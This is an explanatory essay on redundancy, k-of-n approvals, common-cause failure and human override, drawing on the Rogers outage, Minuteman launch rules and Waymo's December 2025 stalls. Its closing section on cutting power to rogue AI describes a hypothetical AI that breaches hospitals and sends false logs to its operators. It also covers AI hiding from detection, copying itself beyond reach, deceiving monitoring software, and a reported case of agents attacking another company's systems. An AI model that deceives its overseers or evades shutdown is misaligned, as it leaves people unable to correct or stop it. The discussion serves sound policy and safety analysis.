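The benefit of a backup depends on what it shares with the main centre. Suppose each centre is out of action for one hour in every 1,000, or about nine hours a year. If they fail independently, both are out at once for only about 30 seconds a year. A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly separate parts for one shared reason, such as a faulty update to software that both centres use. If q is the share of time each centre is out, and a fraction β of that time comes from shared causes, then:

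share of time both are out = βq + ((1 − β)q)²

If each centre is out 0.1% of the time (q = 0.001) and a tenth of that downtime comes from causes that take out both centres (β = 0.1), both are out together for about 53 minutes a year, roughly 100 times longer than if their outages were independent. Almost all of this time comes from the shared causes, so adding a third centre with the same software would hardly reduce it.

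NERC's standard also requires a process for keeping the backup consistent with the main centre. This is sensible, since operators who arrive in an emergency need familiar screens and current data. But the easiest way to keep the centres consistent is to install the same software in both, so a bad update can affect both. An owner could wait a week before updating the backup to catch problems at the main centre first, but the backup would then also get its security fixes a week late.

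### The Rogers outage of July 2022

The Canadian telecommunications company Rogers had plenty of duplicate equipment when its whole network failed on 8 July 2022. At 4:43 a.m., during an upgrade, its staff removed a filter that limited the information one group of routers, the devices that direct network traffic, passed to another. The core routers had no overload limit and crashed within minutes when they received too much information. More than 12 million customers lost service, according to Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a report for the Canadian telecoms regulator, the CRTC. Rogers restored service gradually until 7:00 the next morning.

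Rogers had duplicate links between its core sites and duplicate mobile equipment in each region. But its mobile and fixed-line services shared one core, so when that core failed, the spare equipment had nothing to connect to.

Rogers' tools for repairing the network also depended on the core. Engineers normally reached the routers through a separate management network, but it ran over the equipment that had crashed. The operations centre had no backup link from another company, so Rogers had to send people to the routers. Staff also used Rogers phones, so the company had to send SIM cards from other mobile networks to its remote sites to let them talk to each other. Staff took about 14 hours to identify the cause, partly because they could not see the routers' error logs at first.

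A backup helps only if something detects that the original has failed. Rogers's radio masts stayed on while the core of its network was down, so the network still appeared available to many customers' phones, and they did not switch automatically to another company's network for emergency calls.

Rogers had also relaxed a form of shared authorisation. It first rated the seven-phase upgrade as high risk, but its risk-scoring software lowered the sixth phase to low risk after the earlier phases went well. Staff could therefore remove the filter without senior approvals or a laboratory test. The earlier successes were weak evidence that the sixth phase was safe, because it involved a different step.

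Rogers has since built a separate management network, added links from other companies and given its incident teams phones that do not depend on Rogers. The CRTC's *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024) concluded that these measures had dealt with the cause of the outage. Rogers also decided to give its mobile service its own core, but had not finished when Xona Partners reported. Xona Partners did not call the shared core a design flaw, because many large carriers make the same choice to balance cost and performance. But the carrier saves the money, while hospitals and people trying to call an ambulance bear much of the risk.

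### Requiring k of n approvals

Shared authorisation usually follows a k-of-n rule, under which at least k of n approval holders must agree before the equipment acts. A higher k makes misuse harder, but it also makes it easier for absences to block a proper order. Let c be the chance that a holder would approve a harmful order, and u the chance that a holder is unavailable when needed. If holders are independent, then:

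chance of misuse = Σ C(n, i) cⁱ (1 − c)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

chance that absences block a proper order = Σ C(n, i) uⁱ (1 − u)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from n − k + 1 to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i holders out of n. The table uses invented values of 5% for c and 10% for u.

| Rule | Misuse possible | Proper order blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One of one | 5% | 10% |
| One of two | 9.75% | 1% |
| Two of two | 0.25% | 19% |
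| Two of three | 0.73% | 2.8% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.86% |

A separately run second control centre resembles a one-of-two scheme, in which either operator can act alone. Compared with a single centre, it makes a blockage ten times less likely but almost doubles the chance of misuse. A two-of-two scheme, in which both operators must approve, greatly reduces misuse, but one sick or sleeping operator blocks every action. A three-of-five scheme does better than a single operator on both counts, because it requires three people to approve and still works when two are unavailable.

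Shared control takes more people, and time to reach them. An owner could therefore require it only for the most dangerous commands, such as disconnecting more than a quarter of a city, and exempt emergencies. Somebody would still have to decide which commands count as emergencies, and a dishonest manager would try to classify a harmful command as one.

Holders may also withhold approval in order to cause harm. One dishonest holder can stop a utility from reconnecting a district under a two-of-two rule, while a three-of-five rule raises the number needed to three.

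### When the approvals are not independent

Five people who work for one company may all approve a harmful order for the same reason. Suppose s is the chance that a shared cause, such as pressure from their employer, makes every holder approve. If q is each holder's separate chance of approving when the shared cause is absent, then:

chance of misuse = s + (1 − s) × M(q)

M(q) is the earlier misuse formula with q in place of c. In the next table, each holder's total chance of approving a harmful order stays at 5%, but a growing part of it comes from the shared cause.

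| Part of the 5% that is shared | Two of two | Three of five |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.12% |
| 1 percentage point | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 2.5 percentage points | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| All 5 percentage points | 5% | 5% |

If just one percentage point of each operator's risk comes from a cause that affects all five, misuse is about nine times as likely under a rule requiring three of five approvals as it would be if the risks were independent. If the whole risk is shared, the rule gives no more protection than requiring one operator's approval.

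Shared control should limit how many approvals each organisation holds, as well as how many each person holds. If an order needs approval from three of five holders, no organisation should have more than two of them, because with three it could approve or block an order alone. A utility might therefore give two approvals to its own staff, two to a neighbouring grid company and one to a public body. The ceremonies for the internet's root key similarly use key holders from outside the organisations that run it.

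Having the five holders work for separate employers does not help if they all approve through the same app and an intruder can forge approvals in it. An update from a shared supplier can cause the same problem. If the holders are five copies of one AI model, they provide little more protection than one holder would.

The breaker's own controller would have to check the approvals, because if a server at the control centre counts them and then sends the breaker an ordinary command, whoever controls the server can skip the count. The control-authority lock that Corna and Oliveira tested determines which control level a substation device accepts commands from, but it does not make the device wait for a second approval.

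### Minuteman missiles

The US Air Force has used shared authorisation for unstaffed equipment since the 1960s. Its Minuteman nuclear missiles stand in uncrewed silos. It once had 1,000 of these missiles, with an underground launch control centre for every ten, according to the National Park Service's *Launch Control Center Delta-01*. Two officers worked in each centre, so about 200 people on shift commanded all the missiles.

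Only the president can authorise a nuclear launch. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes how officers in one launch centre would then check that the order was genuine, take two launch keys from a safe and turn them in unison. The switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. This counted as one vote, and the missiles needed a second from another centre or an airborne command post. In *The myth of the big red button*, an Air Force account of the current system, Wiese also says that a launch takes two votes from separate crews.

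A group of five centres normally shares 50 missiles. If the crews at any two of the five centres can launch together, the invented percentages above give a misuse chance of about 0.006% and a 0.55% chance that absences block a proper order. Both are lower than under the three-of-five rule, but this arrangement needs ten people on shift. The misuse figure assumes that all ten decide independently and that only their votes can prevent a launch.

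Wiese reports that a crew can also try to block a launch from its centre, but that several other centres can override the attempt if the launch is authorised. He does not say how many are needed. Overriding prevents one disloyal or mistaken crew from disabling the force, but it also makes a conscientious refusal less effective.

If each of the ten officers had a 5% chance of refusing a genuine order, and all ten had to take part, the chance of at least one refusal stopping the launch would be about 40%. But any two crews are enough to launch the missiles, so a launch would be stopped only if at least four of the five crews refused, and the chance of that is about 0.04%. Even if four crews refused, an aircraft could launch the missiles, according to Wiese. The Air Force's reliability programme also screens out people who seem less likely to turn their keys when ordered, as well as those who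 might turn them without an order.

The Minuteman arrangement therefore protects against crews far more than against the president, because the people who carry out the order share the votes, while the president alone makes the decision. A utility with the same arrangement could stop a rogue operator from blacking out a city, but it could not stop a chief executive if several crews were willing to carry out the order.

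#### Shared weaknesses in the missile system

Blair (2015), a Princeton researcher and former launch officer, writes that one of the system's locks was a formality before 1977, because the code that unlocked the missiles was eight zeros and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that this code had never been used to enable or launch a missile. As evidence, Blair cites a 1973 technical manual that shows all the switches set to zero under normal conditions and a launch checklist that has no step for entering a different code.

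The 1977 change came partly from an effort to save staff. The Air Force wanted fewer crews, each on duty more often, so it decided to let one officer nap during a shift. This relaxed the two-person rule, which, as the National Park Service's *Minuteman Missile* explains, was meant to ensure that a second person could notice erratic behaviour or sabotage. To compensate, the Air Force removed the unlock code from the launch centres, so that crews would receive it only with a launch order.

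According to Blair, this was a real gain because two colluding crews could no longer launch without a code from elsewhere. The owner also replaced some human oversight with a technical check before relaxing the rule for crews, although Blair says crews had been sleeping on duty all along.

Rules for staff still have to be enforced. *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes two crews who left their centre's blast door open while one officer slept. The Air Force allows naps only when the door is closed, and it punished both crews.

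*No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that 50 missiles at a base in Wyoming lost communication with their control centre for nearly 45 minutes on 23 October 2010. The crews isolated the fault and moved control of all 50 missiles to one centre, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. An Air Force spokesman said that nobody had found evidence of tampering and that there was never any danger of an unauthorised launch. Experts thought the fault resembled earlier ones at two other bases in the late 1990s. Sharing one network exposed the five control centres to the same fault, but having five also gave the crews somewhere to move control.

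A missile that stays in its silo does no immediate harm, so its designers can require several separate approvals before a launch. A circuit breaker has no equivalent safe position. Opening it may cut off a hospital, and closing it may electrocute a repair crew. A utility can also require separate approvals, but it has to choose more carefully which commands need them, because delaying either action will sometimes cause harm.

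### Why more guards might mean less security

Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear sites could make them less secure. Engineers can build a reliable system from unreliable parts if the parts are independent and any one of them can do the job. Guards often don't meet these conditions, for three reasons.

He called the first common-mode error. Each extra guard might be the insider who helps an attacker, much as each extra engine on an aircraft could start a fire that destroys the plane. According to CISAC's *Insider threats biggest challenge to nuclear security*, insiders carried out or helped with every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known.

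Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people make less effort because they expect somebody else to do the job. Shared approvals are vulnerable to this. Suppose one careful operator catches 90% of improper orders. If two operators must approve each order but both relax and catch only 60%, they catch 84% between them:

1 − (1 − 0.6)² = 0.84

Adding the second operator has made the check worse. It helps only if each of them still catches more than about 68%.

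The third is overcompensation, where extra protection makes people feel safer, so they take more risks. For example, a utility with a backup control centre might postpone repairs to the main one.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security researcher at Harvard, accepted that guards affect each other but disputed how much follows from it. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, pointed out that Sagan's results depend on assumed numbers. In Sagan's example of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 instead. The combined effectiveness of the force then looks very different:

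| Guards | Subtract 15 points each time | Multiply by 0.85 each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% |

Sagan's assumption implies that six guards are useless. Bunn found that implausible because many facilities employ large guard forces. Under his alternative, a third, fourth and fifth guard still help, and guards beyond the fifth reduce the total benefit only slowly.

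Bunn also gave reasons why extra people might improve each other's work. With a larger force, a site can require two people at every critical task. If five guards face three attackers, one traitor among the guards could decide the fight, but one among 20 probably could not. Guards who expect to win are also more likely to stay and fight. But Bunn agreed that hiring in a hurry could lead to weaker background checks and tired staff, and he cited some evidence of both at US nuclear plants after the attacks of September 2001.

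Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, questioned whether the comparison with engineering fits at all and considered redundancy in Sagan's sense of little relevance to nuclear security. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, built a computer simulation from Sagan's hypotheses. In the simulation, insiders could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made this worse. Overcompensation alone did not make extra guards counterproductive, but it left the system more exposed to insiders. The simulation shows that Sagan's mechanisms are consistent with one another, but it cannot show how strong they are at a real site, because its inputs are assumptions too.

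Evidence would do more than further models to settle the question. Sagan later recalled, in CISAC's *Insider Threats* (2017), that the exchange made him and Bunn realise how little good empirical work on insiders existed. Bunn proposed using mock attacks to compare guard forces of different sizes. A utility that tests refusals in a simulator could also check whether the second approver catches improper orders that the first one missed. If the second approver almost never does, requiring a second approval adds little protection.

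Bunn's argument looks stronger for control rooms if the equipment enforces the approvals. If an order needs approval from three of five people, adding a sixth would add one more possible insider, but that person would still need two accomplices. The remaining problem is shirking, because a second person can press the required button without thinking about the order.

### Several suppliers, or several ways in

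Buying equipment from several suppliers can remove a common cause of failure, but each supplier with remote access gives an intruder another way in. Which effect matters more depends on how well the owner separates the equipment.

Suppose a utility has 40 substations, and each supplier has a 2% chance per year of a compromise that lets somebody shut down all the stations it can reach.

| Arrangement | Chance of at least one compromise in a year | Stations lost in a compromise | Average stations lost per year |
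|---|---|---|---|
| One supplier for all 40 | 2% | 40 | 0.8 |
| Four suppliers, each confined to ten stations | 7.8% | Usually 10 | 0.8 |
| Four suppliers, each able to reach all 40 | 7.8% | 40 | 3.1 |

Splitting 40 stations among four separated suppliers leads to nearly four times as many incidents as using one supplier, but the same average loss. Four suppliers are still the better choice if the grid can absorb the loss of ten stations but would collapse if it lost all 40. If each supplier can reach the whole network, buying from four is clearly worse than buying from one. Europe's inverter makers are close to this second case, because several can each control more capacity than the grid holds in reserve.

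Rogers used one supplier for its distribution routers and another for its core routers, but this did not prevent the failure because customers' traffic needed both kinds. A fault that began with one supplier's equipment overloaded the other's. Two suppliers would have helped more if each had provided a complete route that could carry the traffic alone. The separate mobile core that Rogers planned would limit the damage from a similar failure, whichever company made its routers.

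Two brands of controller may contain the same chip, software library or AI model, so they may be less independent than they appear on the purchase order. An owner who pays extra for a second supplier should ask what the two products have in common and require both suppliers to disclose when a part changes.

Diversity also raises running costs, because four systems need four sets of spare parts, security updates and training. A small cooperative with three engineers might maintain one system well but struggle with four. If poorer maintenance raised each supplier's annual chance of a compromise from 2% to 5%, the cooperative would lose an average of two stations a year with four separated suppliers, compared with 0.8 with one well-maintained supplier. It might still accept the higher average to avoid losing all 40 stations at once.

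A utility could instead use two suppliers to check each other, with a breaker carrying out a remote command only when controllers from both agree. If the suppliers are compromised independently, the chance of both being compromised in the same year is 0.04%. But a fault in either controller would block remote commands, and a crew would have to drive out and operate the breaker by hand.

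## Human override

An override is a human action that takes control away from an automatic system or a remote operator, such as when a crew drives out to a substation and works a breaker by hand. Ukrainian crews restored power this way in 2015, and operators at a Polish heat and power plant did something similar when they reset its controllers in 2025. Many safety rules, including Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, assume that somebody can step in like this, which requires more than a stop button.

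### Four conditions

An override works only if the person using it has authority, a working way to intervene, enough knowledge and enough time. Suppose a storm brings a live power line down across a road, and an automatic system keeps switching the line back on because it treats the fault as temporary. The table shows what an engineer needs in order to stop it.

| Condition | What the engineer needs | How it can fail |
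|---|---|---|
| Authority | Permission to switch off the line without asking whoever runs the automatic system | A manager has to approve it first |
| Working means | A switch or command that the breaker still obeys | The storm has cut the remote link |
| Knowledge | An accurate picture of which line is down and who else it supplies | The screen shows a healthy line |
| Time | Enough minutes to notice, decide and act before somebody touches the wire | The alarm arrives among 500 others |

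The override works only if all four conditions hold at once. If each held 90% of the time, independently of the others, the override would work only about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). The failures tend to coincide, however, because a storm that cuts the link also fills the screen with alarms. This overlap makes the override work more often overall, but it concentrates the failures in emergencies, when people most need it.

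### Remote stops, local control and physical limits

An operator at a control centre can send a stop command to hundreds of sites within seconds. But the command can fail to stop the equipment if the remote link is broken or a controller has been altered.

Local control, such as the key at a breaker, doesn't need the remote link, but somebody has to travel to the site, and a crew can visit only one site at a time.

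A physical limit works without anyone having to make a decision. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, and no command from a screen can hold it shut. But it will release the tank's contents even if someone is standing underneath.

| Means | Works without the remote link? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Remote stop command | No | The equipment may not receive it or may not obey |
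| Local control | Yes | A person has to be there |
| Physical limit | Yes | It responds only to the danger its designers had in mind |

Designs for very small nuclear reactors combine these approaches. *Risk Analysis for Remote Operation of Microreactors* (Culler, Oncken and colleagues, 2024) assesses a proposal to run reactors of about 20 megawatts or less from a distant control centre. Safety would still depend on automatic controls at the reactor. If the power failed, gravity would insert the control rods, which stop the nuclear reaction, and the valves would move to a safe position. A remote intruder could not disable the force that inserts the rods, although a mechanical fault could still jam one.

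Two digital twins, software models that predict how the reactor will respond, would also check each remote command, one at the control centre and the other at the reactor. A server at the reactor would forward the command only if both predicted a safe result. This is stronger than a check at the control centre alone, but if the twins are copies of the same model, both could wrongly predict that the same command is safe.

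Culler and colleagues scored the worst risks at 20 out of 25 without protective measures. They concluded that standard measures could keep remote operation from being dramatically riskier than local operation. This was an early assessment of a concept, and the scores were the team's own judgements. A safe shutdown can also do harm, because a remote town that depends on the reactor would lose its electricity.

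Designers can also make a machine run only while it keeps receiving a permission signal, rather than run until it receives a stop signal. Cutting the link then stops the machine instead of leaving it out of control. This suits machines that are safe when stopped. But if thousands of machines share one link, a single outage stops them all, and some may stop where they are a danger.

### Bainbridge's ironies

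In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published *Ironies of Automation*, a short paper on why automated plants still depend on people. Designers often automate a job because they consider people unreliable. They then leave people the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge argued that automation makes it harder for operators to take over. Physical skills fade without practice, and so does the ability to recall the right knowledge quickly. An operator taking over also needs to know what the process has been doing. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to learn this. An operator who has to step in at once must act on much less information.

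Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can help, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working.

The last irony in Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" is that the most successful automation may need the most spending on training, because operators get less practice when a system rarely needs their help. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or giving them simulator practice where that is impractical. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so operators also need to learn general strategies.

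Later evidence from aviation supports part of this. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying and instrument-scanning skills were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practised them. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument.

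If control rooms are similar, a utility that only checks whether its staff can still close a breaker by hand is testing the skill least likely to fade. It should also test whether they can work out which breakers to close, and in what order, without their usual screens. However, sixteen pilots are a small sample, and airline pilots have regular simulator checks that many substation crews do not.

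### How many machines one person can supervise

Owners usually want each remote operator to look after several machines. Suppose a machine runs unaided for N minutes and then needs a person's attention for I minutes. If it never has to wait, one full cycle takes N + I minutes, of which the person works for I. The most machines that one person can serve is therefore:

(N + I) / I = N/I + 1

If each machine can run unattended for 20 minutes and then needs one minute of an operator's attention, one person can handle 21 machines. If a shared disturbance such as a storm means that every machine needs help after two minutes, the limit falls to three.

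| Situation | N (minutes) | I (minutes) | Machines per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 20 | 1 | 21 |
| Ordinary day, plus a minute to understand each request | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| Shared disturbance | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Shared disturbance, plus a minute to understand each request | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An owner who has assigned one operator to 21 machines will need seven operators as soon as the disturbance begins. With only one operator, each machine runs for two minutes, waits 18 minutes and then gets one minute of help. It runs about 10% of the time, compared with 95% on an ordinary day.

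The formula is optimistic even in calm conditions, because it assumes that requests never overlap. If the gaps between requests and the time each request takes vary at random (with exponential distributions), and one person oversees 21 machines, each machine waits about three minutes on average. That may not matter for a parked delivery robot, but it is too long for a machine that needs help within 60 seconds.

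It also counts only average workload. Suppose two ships call for help at the same moment, each is 60 seconds from a collision, and each takes the operator 40 seconds to deal with. The operator finishes with the second ship after 80 seconds, 20 seconds too late, even if nothing else happens all day.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at an electrical substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed them to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

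Waymo's cars handled the power outage at first. A Waymo manager told a city hearing that the difficulty grew as the outage continued into the evening, according to The Voice of San Francisco. More cars reached intersections where the traffic lights were out, more of them sent requests for help, and the remote staff fell behind.

After the hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reported that the city had counted more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes these as stops of two minutes or more. The count may include some cars several times, since 1,500 would be half of Waymo's national fleet. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services. One delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

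Waymo told KQED that it had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. By the formula, one operator can handle 43 vehicles if each runs unaided for at least 42 times as long as a request takes, for example 21 minutes between half-minute requests. If the 70 operators work in three shifts, each operator on duty covers about 130 vehicles, and the cars would have to run unaided for three times as long.

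If a third of the fleet entered a blacked-out area and each of those 1,000 cars needed half a minute of help every four minutes, one operator could handle nine of them, so the group would need about 111 operators. The other 2,000 cars would still need 47, bringing Waymo's total to 158 operators instead of 70.

The four minutes and the 1,000 cars are invented, because Waymo has not published how often its cars asked for help or how long each request took. Without those figures, the blackout can only illustrate the formula, by showing how one shared cause made many cars need the same few people at once.

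People in the city had no good way to override the cars. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's line for first responders 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher waited on hold for 53 minutes. Lightsource reports that the mayor phoned a Waymo chief executive to ask the company to remove the cars. Firefighters could see which car was in the way but usually needed someone at Waymo to move it. A tow truck or roadside crew had to come in about 60 cases, and first responders moved two cars themselves.

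| Condition | Remote worker at Waymo | Firefighter in the street |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Yes | To clear the road, but not to command the fleet |
| Working means | Yes, while the link worked | A phone line with a long queue, or moving the car by hand |
| Knowledge | What the car's sensors showed | A direct view of the street |
| Time | Too little for so many requests | Too little to wait on hold |

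Waymo has responded mostly by reducing the number of requests. The company can now send the whole fleet a message about a regional outage, so that cars at dark traffic lights "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", as a manager said in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). This raises N in the formula by removing a human check. The change would probably have prevented many of the stalls, and Waymo's cars had already crossed thousands of dark junctions without incident. But a single mistaken message would now change how every car behaves.

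More staff or better messages won't help if the link to the cars fails. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the same power cut knocked out mobile phone networks, and an earthquake could do much worse damage to them. Philip Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly. That proof should include what a car does when it can't reach a remote operator.

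Stalled cars can also block each other. Staff may have to move particular cars before others can leave, according to a commentary from Stanford University's Center for Internet and Society. Moving cars in the right order is difficult if the remote system treats each request separately. An operator could answer 20 requests correctly and still leave a street jammed if the car at the front is still waiting for a response.

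### One ship or three

Experiments can measure how handling several machines affects an operator more precisely than a blackout can. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people to guide simulated vehicles through road works. Between one and four vehicles needed help at once, and participants had 120 seconds to deal with all of them. Participants could handle several requests, but their performance got worse. Pilot tests had shown that handling four was highly demanding.

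Participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw a path by dragging a mouse, and they preferred to choose from paths that the software suggested. Better software can therefore lower I, although a person who only picks from a list may miss a danger that none of the suggestions accounts for. The simulation left out communication delays, which would slow real work.

*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and colleagues, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment on ships. In it, 32 people, some of them trained navigators and others video game players, supervised simulated ferries from a shore control centre. Each had to step in twice, once when the automation detected the problem and handed over control, and once when the participant had to notice the problem without help.

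The researchers varied five things at random:

| Factor | Settings compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse performance with three |
| Time available to act | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse with 20 seconds |
| Software that supports decisions | Present or absent | Worse without it |
| Passive watching beforehand | 5 or 30 minutes | More boredom, but only minor effects on performance |
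| Background | Navigator or gamer | Neither group did better overall |

This is good evidence that supervising three ships is harder than supervising one, but it doesn't show how many ships are too many. Five factors with two settings each give 32 combinations, and there were only enough participants to test one person per combination. An earlier version of the paper, by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng (2023), reported that gamers had an advantage in some combinations and that watching for longer did affect performance when time was short. The results on gaming and watching time changed between versions, so they deserve less confidence than the findings on vessels, time and software, which appear in both.

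The 30-minute result is also weak evidence against Bainbridge, because she expected attention to fail after about half an hour, and a real shift lasts many hours.

Twenty seconds may be too short for anyone to take over control of a vessel. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments on inland vessels in which takeovers could last longer than that even in simplified conditions. For ordinary merchant ships, a survey suggested that it can take minutes to respond and understand the situation, partly because an officer may have to walk to the controls. Christensen and colleagues knew of no published demonstration that one operator could reliably supervise several vessels in realistic conditions. Most shore centres still assign one operator to one vessel.

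Operators supervising several ships can also mix them up. Man and Persson describe earlier research on "carryover effects", in which an operator attributes information about one ship to another. An operator with only one ship would not make this mistake, which is an advantage of one-to-one supervision that the formula N/I + 1 does not account for.

Christensen and colleagues tried to gain time instead. When their vessel meets something unusual, such as a boat on fire, an AI model that interprets camera images picks one cautious manoeuvre from a short list that other software has checked for clear water. The model can also hold the vessel still. The operator can take over with a joystick at any time. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, models that answered in under ten seconds interpreted the scenes nearly as well as slower ones, and a trial on the water showed that the whole sequence could work.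 The trial involved one vessel, so it provides little evidence about whether one person could supervise ten.

A fallback manoeuvre cannot put out a fire on board. *Emergency Response for Uncrewed MASS Passenger Ferries* describes an exercise with professional rescuers on an uncrewed river ferry, covering a person overboard, a fire, an evacuation and a lost link to shore. The exercise revealed problems with coordination, communication and physical access to the ferry. A crew could at least have begun the evacuation before the rescuers arrived.

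### Who has to be in charge

The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, has been drafting a code for autonomous ships. The draft that Christensen and colleagues quote would require that people can override a ship's automatic navigation "at all times" and take control immediately. If the ship leaves the conditions it can handle, it would have to notify the operator and enter a fallback state that its designers set in advance. The navigation system would need human approval to change the voyage plan. Christensen and colleagues warn that the text might still change.

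A ship's controls could meet a requirement for humans to be able to take over "immediately" even if the operator isn't ready to act. The software can hand over the rudder in a fraction of a second, but the operator may need 20 seconds or several minutes to understand what to do with it. A stricter rule would limit the time between the alarm and a sensible action by the operator, and would require owners to show that operators can meet the limit while supervising their usual number of ships.

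From July 2026, California law requires driverless car companies to staff a phone line that connects first responders to a human operator within 30 seconds. KQED contrasts this with the 53 minutes that a dispatcher spent on hold during the blackout. A fast answer is not enough, though, because the operator still has to move the car.

Culler and colleagues wrote in October 2024 that nuclear power had not yet adopted remote operation, which is already common elsewhere in energy. But the pressure to change is strong, since they expect that microreactors will be affordable only with fewer people on site. If a reactor that supplies a town of 1,000 people needs the same shift of operators as one that supplies a million, each customer pays about 1,000 times as much for operators.

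### Cutting the power to an AI system

Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND told the Arizona Daily Star that pulling the plug on a dangerous AI system could be "trivially easy" at the scale of one building (*AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*). *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), concludes that US authorities could not do it both quickly and lawfully.

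An electrician can disconnect a building in minutes, but an official needs legal authority to force a company to allow it, and nobody has tested which law would apply. Colgan and colleagues think that if companies refuse to act, the realistic option is to go to court, which takes time. They treat cutting power from the grid as the last of six responses.

| Response | Who acts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
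| Detect the problem | Developer or the company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing |
| Disconnect it from the network and cancel its passwords | Developer or cloud company | It has accounts nobody knows about |
| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on other people's machines |
| Shut down the building | Data centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach them |
| Force others to cut its network connections | Internet companies | One missed connection is enough |
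| Cut grid power | Utility or government | Backup power keeps the building running |

Disconnecting a data centre from the grid may not stop an AI system, because data centres install backup power to survive exactly this event. Colgan and colleagues point to two recent cases in which data centres kept running after losing their grid connection. If a site has 48 hours of diesel and the utility disconnects it at noon on Monday, the AI system can run until noon on Wednesday, or longer if a tanker delivers more fuel. Officials would also have to enter the building and stop the generators.

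Colgan and colleagues describe a case where a power cut might still make sense. A medium-sized firm adapts a licensed AI model for cyber operations and runs it in a rented part of a data centre. Over several weeks, the AI breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and sends the firm false logs. The original developer does not control the adapted copy and so cannot shut it down. The hardware's location is known, and the AI has not copied itself elsewhere.

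The last of these assumptions matters most. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an AI system can move to other computers faster than people can detect the move and issue an order. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training it, so a copy could run in many more places than the original could have been trained.

Even when it works, cutting power to a data centre would also shut down other tenants' computers, some of which may hold medical records or run part of a utility. The building's operator could switch off only the machines that need to be stopped. This is one reason for officials to agree on a procedure with data centre operators beforehand, rather than plan to disconnect them from the grid.

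Contracts might provide some of the missing authority. Fortune (2026) reports that in August 2025 Google agreed with two American utilities to reduce its data centres' machine-learning work when the grid is under strain. A similar contract could oblige an operator to shut down particular machines on request. Fortune also reports that the terms of such agreements are often secret, so outsiders cannot tell what a data centre would do. A contract also doesn't help if the operator breaks it and the dispute goes to court.

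In the United States, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026, would require the biggest developers to be able to shut down their systems quickly. It would also let the Department of Homeland Security use that ability when necessary, according to The Indian Express' *What is a kill switch* (2026), which reported in September that the bill had stalled. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out that decision. In their example, a duty on the original developer would achieve nothing unless it also covered the copies that customers run.

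OpenAI is trying to automate shutdowns so that they don't have to wait for a person. After its agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, it set a goal of "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An automatic stop can act within seconds, like a protective relay on a power line. People decide in advance what should trigger it, but it isn't a human override. They would still need a separate stop they can trigger themselves, in case the monitoring software misses something or the AI system deceives it.

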